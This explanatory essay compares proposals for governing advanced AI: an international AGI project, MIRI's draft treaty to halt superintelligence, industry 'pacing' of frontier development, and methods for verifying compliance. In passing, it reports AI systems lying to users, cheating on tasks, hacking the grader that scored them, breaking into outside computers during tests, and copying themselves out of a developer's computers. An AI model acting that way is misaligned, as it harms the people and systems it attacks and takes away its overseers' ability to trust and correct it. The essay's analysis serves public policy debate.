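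The United States may refuse to share its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and others, quotes Trump as declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a president who believes this has little reason to give other countries a veto. MacAskill replies that America's partners could offer to share the costs and supply talented researchers, or threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers depend on. He admits that such threats are very unlikely today, and expects them to become plausible only if leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is near. A joint project may therefore become politically possible only when there is very little time left to set it up.

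MacAskill himself has become more hesitant. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, he says that a software-only intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

### Members, terms and safeguards

The smallest workable membership depends on which countries could break the monopoly. Researchers could estimate which countries are able to train a model above the limit within, say, two years, with and without imported chips. If China could do it even without imports, a project that excluded China would not have a monopoly. The estimate would also show how much the project loses by leaving out Taiwan, home of the leading chipmaker, from the founding group.

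It is also unclear what terms a leading state would accept. The United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, when it did not get weighted votes. It may want even more control over AI than it had over satellites. Former negotiators could test draft terms in exercises, with one team playing an American government two years ahead in AI and another playing one two months ahead. Teams playing China should also take part, since the main race, between the United States and China, would continue if only American allies accepted the bargain.

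Safeguards against capture need both legal and technical work. Lawyers would have to decide whether one founding country could use a kill switch alone, which would give even a small country like New Zealand a veto over the whole project. Engineers would have to find out whether several governments can jointly control a model while it is running, not only while it is in storage. Someone would also have to monitor the company the project hires, because its staff would work with the model every day and could try to make it loyal to themselves.

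## Could the world agree to stop?

An international project like MacAskill's would still build AGI, but under shared control. Members of the halt school object that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, however many countries share the project.

### The case for stopping

The argument for stopping has three premises: superintelligence may arrive soon, nobody knows how to control it, and losing control of it would be permanent, so people could not learn from the mistake. The conclusion is that the world should stop developing superintelligence before anyone builds it, and resume only when researchers know how to control it.

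In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI turn this argument into a draft treaty. They support the premise about timing with forecasts of when AI will be able to automate AI research. The median dates range from 2028 to 2033. On control, they point out that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them. Models lie to users and cheat on tasks even though their developers try to prevent it. As for permanence, a system able to overpower humanity could also stop anyone from correcting it.

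Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, because industries such as nuclear power guard against far less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people. They want to stop well before AI becomes dangerous because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

Critics reject different parts of this argument. People who see AI as a normal technology doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would escape ordinary controls. Some AI companies accept the danger but hope that AI systems can do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be too weak for this, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. Nobody has settled whether some systems would be capable enough to help and still weak enough to be safe. Supporters of a national lead or of deterrence can accept every premise and still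 reject the conclusion, because they expect a rival to keep developing AI.

### The Off Switch and the Halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separate the ability to stop from the decision to do so. The ability, which they call an Off Switch, consists of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Officials would have to know where the chips are, which laws allow them to close a project, and who gives the order. A first version could cover the United States alone. In the Halt, governments would use the switch to stop work on the most advanced AI, possibly for decades.

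Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want an Off Switch. It would help against terrorists with a dangerous model, or against an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. Building one does not commit anyone to using it. Building one could also take years, so a government that waits until it wants to stop may be unable to. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper adds that a disaster might come without any smaller accident first as a warning.

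But the switch would have drawbacks even if nobody ever used it. Governments would have to track large stocks of chips and acquire new powers over companies, and they could abuse those powers. Barnett and Scher accept this, and they rate a Halt as having a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control but a medium risk of locking in a bad political order.

They expect a Halt to begin with an emergency response or a short pause, which would give governments time to arrange a long moratorium. The United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone elsewhere to catch up.

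### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. The United States and China would form an Executive Council and try to bring in almost every other country. A technical body would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. The rules for training depend on how much compute a developer uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs no permission |
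| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about three times as much compute as the upper limit allows. So the treaty would forbid training new general models with as much compute as some models already in use, although people could keep using the existing ones. It would also treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the resulting model could do.

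Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Private owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, and factories could go on making AI chips under supervision. Someone just within the limit would need about two years of continuous computing to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

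The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread over many small sites, and into faster AI chips. Specialised work, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without this rule people could eventually build dangerous systems with very few chips. Their closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Whether that is constitutional remains unresolved.

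Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the AI hardware of a country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The halt school therefore relies partly on the same threat as the deterrence school. Inspections would make rival projects easier to detect than under MAIM, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would have made no promise about how it would respond to an attack.

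The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and mention stronger measures, such as letting each country install kill switches in the other's data centres.

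Surprise inspections have a similar weakness. They need the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. The two countries could still watch each other with spies and satellites, but the formal procedure is weakest in the countries most able to build superintelligence.

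Part of the draft may already be out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. If Rendall and his co-authors are right that coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, a treaty signed today might also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues expect such controls to be much more invasive.

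They also acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign. Their plan therefore starts with small steps, such as joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these steps, though it places no limits on AI.

Other advocates of a halt describe what they would build instead. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three co-authors, would ban superintelligence for twenty years while countries build the institutions to govern it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He would allow powerful tools that lack this combination, such as a system that does only one kind of science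 brilliantly. MIRI's draft also permits narrow tools, but it relies more on a low compute limit, which is easier to measure than autonomy or generality.

### Who supports a ban?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Five Nobel laureates signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

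The coalition is unusually broad, but the Statement is very short. It doesn't mention inspectors, air strikes or limits on research, so signing it is not an endorsement of anything like MIRI's draft. It also leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree and how to measure public support.

The best evidence about public opinion comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute published the same month. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers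 think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

After reading this, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about another 34% wanted developers to confirm first that it was safe and controllable. Only 16% favoured developing it through normal business or as quickly as possible. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. However, 59% also thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop it.

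The survey shows that Americans are wary, but it is weaker evidence that they would support a treaty. The remark about weeks may have alarmed people who had never thought about the subject, and respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that safety should come first. A harder test would be to ask them whether they would still want a halt if it slowed medical research, or if they suspected China of cheating. The survey also covers only one of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

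### What earlier bans achieved

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles gave so little warning that both sides had reason to feel safer without them. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspectors could watch former missile factories for thirteen years. The inspectors weighed departing vehicles and sometimes X-rayed them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

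So hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections and keep a ban for decades. But the missiles were easy to count and had no civilian use, and each country kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. An AI halt would require both countries to give up progress in a technology that their companies and armies want, with nothing comparable to replace it.

North Korea is a discouraging case. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Intelligence from other countries later suggested that it was producing undeclared plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but the programme continued. Other governments had known for years that something was wrong, but they had no response that was strong enough to stop North Korea and whose consequences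 they were willing to accept.

Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the same treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states low. Since it took effect in 1970, four countries have had nuclear weapons outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Four exceptions in half a century is a fairly good result for nuclear weapons, but if the halt school is right about superintelligence, a single exception could be fatal. A halt would therefore have to work much better than one of the most successful arms agreements.

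Barnett and Scher say that there is no perfect precedent for such an agreement. Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but these technologies usually offered modest short-term benefits compared with AI. However, Maas argues in the essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people assume. Technologies that nobody built are easy to forget, so a list of famous inventions makes progress look more inevitable than it was.

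### Could someone cheat with hidden chips?

A moratorium is stable only if each side expects the others to keep it, and existing chips make that harder to expect. The danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total, so it won't shrink much when new chips soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

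By their figures for chip speed, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would pass the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four months. It would take some three centuries to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the level above which countries would need permission under MacAskill's plan, and even 1,000 chips would take three decades. Small hidden clusters could therefore easily exceed the treaty's limit, but they could not match a very large training run unless training methods became far more efficient.

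A lasting halt therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which may be its weakest part. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. The ban would probably slow such research a good deal, because most scientists want legal jobs, funding and publications, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

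### The price of waiting

During a halt, people would go without whatever good a superintelligence might have done. Suppose that building one now carries a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people, that a halt would remove this risk, and that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death. The risk then amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a halt longer than about thirteen years would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

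The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the halt could last more than 130 years before it did more harm than good. If the halt removed only half of the risk, these periods would be half as long. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent can justify a much longer wait. Two people may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about a thirty-year halt, because one expects more from superintelligence or cares less about the distant future.

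### Who would control the enforcers?

MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China great power over other countries. The two could amend it between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Inside each country, officials would monitor researchers' jobs and punish forbidden work. A government that already persecutes scientists could use these powers for its own purposes.

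Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong answer for someone who thinks such a system is coming soon, but someone who doubts that has no greater danger to weigh against the surveillance. The draft does include some protection, since whistleblowers could claim asylum in other member countries and neither the United States nor China could change the limits alone.

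### Ending a halt, or losing one

Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and agreed on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to take development further. But during a halt, researchers could practise only on systems much weaker than the ones they fear. To test whether their methods keep working as models grow, they could hide a harmful goal in permitted models of different sizes and ask independent teams to find and remove it. If the teams did worse on larger models, governments would have a reason to continue the halt. If they did equally well at every size, governments could raise the limit in small steps and repeat the test.

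Someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. The United States and China must both agree to any lasting change, so either could prolong the halt after the other wanted to end it. Either could also refuse to lower the limits if better methods made small training runs dangerous.

How long a halt could last depends on how quickly AI improves despite it. Researchers could study this before any treaty exists by giving small teams 100 chips and only published methods, then measuring how much better their models become each year. If progress is fast, leaders may eventually have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves. The 1987 missile treaty lasted 32 years, and Barnett and Scher think alignment may also take decades.

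## Could developers slow down together without stopping?

The pacing school's members, unlike the halt school's, want the leading developers to keep improving their systems, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. They think each developer would slow down if it knew that the others would too. A few American companies could start by giving one another that assurance. Governments would then have to bring China into the arrangement, or Chinese developers would gain on the companies that had slowed down.

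### From a pledge to a condition

The idea grew out of promises that companies made separately. In an if-then commitment, a company says in advance that if a model has a specified dangerous ability, it will not go further without specified safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these commitments to the first version of a software product. They were often vague and came with little justification, but companies could improve them through use, whereas research on the risks might take decades to mature.

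Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of these commitments, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was that a pause would slow Anthropic but not a rival close behind it.

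Karnofsky had expected companies to revise their commitments, but this revision removed the most demanding part. Under the new condition, Anthropic will also seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

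*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes ways to link one developer's pause to another's. In the loosest version, developers pause voluntarily, and the only pressure to do so comes from the public. Developers could also agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, or they could let a single auditor test all their models and all pause if any model failed. In the strictest version, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

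### The open letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,290, and the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

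The signatories point out that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they want to be able to slow down if necessary but do not ask anyone to slow down now. In this respect the letter resembles Barnett and Scher's proposal for an Off Switch.

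In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that it was time to slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that development could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The attack on Hugging Face that summer also alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

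He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
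- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. If he is right, slowing down late is better than slowing down early, but companies will also have the most to lose commercially by then.

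### What the companies did in 2026

Companies slowed down several times in 2026, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the Hugging Face attack had forced his company to pause training. He added that developers might have to pace themselves so that society had time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

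The table sets out four pauses. The sources, in order, are OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

| Company and date | What it paused | What came before | How long |
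|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some of the later training of its newest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task | Probably less than two months |
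| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January |

The estimate for OpenAI's September pause is based on later events. OpenAI called off the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of that month. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google had also released new models.

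So companies will sometimes stop valuable work at their own expense, without a treaty or a law. This is weaker evidence that they can slow down together, because each company decided alone and three of the four pauses followed a failure. OpenAI says it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Caution may cost companies less than they fear, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. However, it had been listed for only eleven days, and a one-day price change can have many causes.

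The pauses were also much shorter than the delay Amodei wants. Almost nine six-week pauses would be needed to make up a year. The non-profit evaluator METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, it would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

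In September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

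The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. None of its four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. But the signatories also agreed to meet to set standards, and they could later use those meetings to discuss limits.

### Waiting periods and thresholds

More specific proposals followed in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

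A waiting period makes little difference while each new model takes many months to build, but it would matter much more if AI made research very fast. If a model could produce its successor in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year without a wait, about 17 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. A company could still get around the limit by making each generation a bigger step, or by continuing its research with an older model during the wait.

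A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond what they could understand. They did not say who would enforce the limits.

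Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, had published his own warning on 22 November. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, and thinks the whole industry will probably have to leave what he calls the "default path". Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he does not say whether Meta is on that path. In a later post, included in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself.

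### Does anyone need an agreement?

Zuckerberg had implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's earlier report, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back its own model. If every company delays a model whenever it finds a problem, nobody has to negotiate. But in a close race, each delay hurts a company more if its rivals carry on, which is why Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge to pause. Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power has the same difficulty, because a laboratory that followed it alone would fall behind in research.

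An agreement might be illegal, however. Competition law generally forbids rivals from restricting output together, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A government could grant an exemption or impose the limits itself, in which case the companies would not have to agree with each other. Legislation takes time, and in the meantime Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards.

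Companies might also break such an agreement or commit to less than they appear to. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In that case, companies would slow their releases but keep racing in private, where unreleased models could help build their successors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress can make a joint slowdown collapse.

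Embedded evaluators are supposed to prevent this. OpenAI promised to accept them soon after Anthropic did, which supports Amodei's claim that good practices can spread through competition. But Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that a determined company could not game.

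### China, incumbents and the case for a halt

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the plan. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development". That reaction is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety.

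Amodei believes the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead, but his own figures make this doubtful. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If they alone slowed down enough to lose a year or two of progress, China would catch up. Tighter chip controls and better security could slow China as well, and Chinese developers who imitate American models would have less to imitate. Unless China slowed for these reasons, American companies could safely give up only a few months of progress, and a longer delay would depend on China slowing down too.

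Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questions Amodei's motives. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage over newcomers. Amodei replies that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules. A rule that benefits Anthropic may also benefit the public, but Karpf's objection is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits.

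Members of the halt school think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are so great, and he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong. Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country, which would show how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China and how much on his confidence that careful work can make AI safe.

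### What would be paced, and for what?

Supporters of pacing disagree about what to limit. Amodei's waiting period limits how often AI can help build its successor, while Zuckerberg would limit the computing power used for this work. OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

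AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats such quantities as imperfect substitutes for the real target, risk. Its preferred rule would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% existential risk per month, and have independent assessors enforce it. A company that stayed just below that limit would still create a risk of about 11% over a year, so the limit would have to be much lower or apply only briefly. The assessors would also need a reliable way to estimate such small probabilities, which nobody has yet. Several teams could assess the same unreleased model without seeing each other's results, to find out how much their estimates differ.

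It is also unclear whether a slowdown would make AI safer or only postpone the danger. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. It could publish the security and alignment tests it wants to pass and let its embedded evaluators report how the results changed during the delay. If six weeks of extra work produced no measurable improvement, there would be less reason to expect much from an extra year. Even if the results improved, researchers would still have to find out whether the same methods worked on the next model.

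## Could anyone check that an agreement was being kept?

A slowdown that includes China depends on verification, as do a halt and an international project. A government that cannot check what happens in a rival's data centres has to take the rival's word for it, and few governments would risk their security on that.

### What inspectors would have to establish

The most detailed breakdown of the problem comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review. In their scheme, organisations first declare, confidentially, which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to establish three things:

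- Nobody is hiding a large training run, whether in a secret data centre or in a known one.
- The declared computers do what their owners say they do.
- The resulting models stay within the agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of training compute or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

A sensible cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a false declaration but only a 50% chance of finding a secret data centre, the cheat will build the secret data centre. The chance of detection is then 50%, and better checks on declarations would not raise it.

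Most proposals concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and people can copy a finished model without leaving a trace. Electricity has too many other uses. Advanced chips take up space, give off heat and cannot be copied, and only a few companies can make them.

But counting chips is not enough, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Shavit (2023) compares them to uranium centrifuges, which can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have to know how a country runs its centrifuges as well as how many it has. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model, sets out a system for checking how AI chips are used, and later proposals build on it.

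### Counting the chips

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number at the factory and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands or was destroyed. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to confirm that they were where the registry listed them. This would make it hard to secretly stockpile new chips, because a few factories make nearly all of them.

A chip registry needs no new technology, but it would start out missing many chips. When Shavit was writing, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments could not locate many of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

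A registry of data centres reveals little about a company's technology, but it could serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same risk and still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Chipmakers are starting to track where their chips are for commercial and legal reasons. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia plans location checks for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, though it has given no start date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, as export controls require, but not which building.

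### Visiting data centres

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering. For owners who do not want foreigners in the building, Shavit suggests removing the storage from the servers selected for inspection and taking them to a neutral site.

Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. If 1% of a country's chips were used in a forbidden training run, 230 random checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Doubling the number of checks would raise the chance to 99%. A smaller run uses fewer chips, so catching it takes more checks. The table applies Shavit's formula to a world with 10 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, where inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. It uses his assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips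 a year.

| Size of run to catch | Checks a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 750 | 1 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 76,000 | 76 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | About 760,000 | 760 |

The top row corresponds to the limit in MacAskill's plan for a joint project, and the bottom row to the ban in MIRI's draft treaty. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. None of these numbers is absurd for an agreement between great powers.

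However, the table is based on two favourable assumptions: that every chip is in the registry, and that chips keep a log of their work that inspectors can read afterwards. Without such logs, visiting inspectors could confirm that the chips were present but not what they had been computing.

### A lesson from chemical weapons

Companies will resist inspections that could expose their trade secrets. The chemical industry had the same worry about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers many ordinary factories. The convention lets the host of a surprise inspection cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether particular listed chemicals are present. Inspectors can then learn whether the factory is making a forbidden substance without learning how it makes its other products.

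The lesson for AI is to agree on a narrow question beforehand and reveal only the answer. Baker and colleagues would do this with a small group of computers that both sides had secured. The inspected country would load its models and records, the inspecting country would load its tests, and only a short result would come out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger version, a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

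An agreement on AI would be harder to check than one on chemicals in one respect. Chemists could list dangerous substances and a reliable test for each, but nobody has an equivalent list for AI models. A government could verify perfectly that a model scored below some limit on a test and still not know whether the model was safe. A leak would also do more damage, because a thief who copies a model can start using it immediately, whereas someone who steals a chemical recipe still needs a factory.

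### Watching power and data

Equipment could monitor a data centre between visits. Power meters are the simplest kind. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a different pattern.

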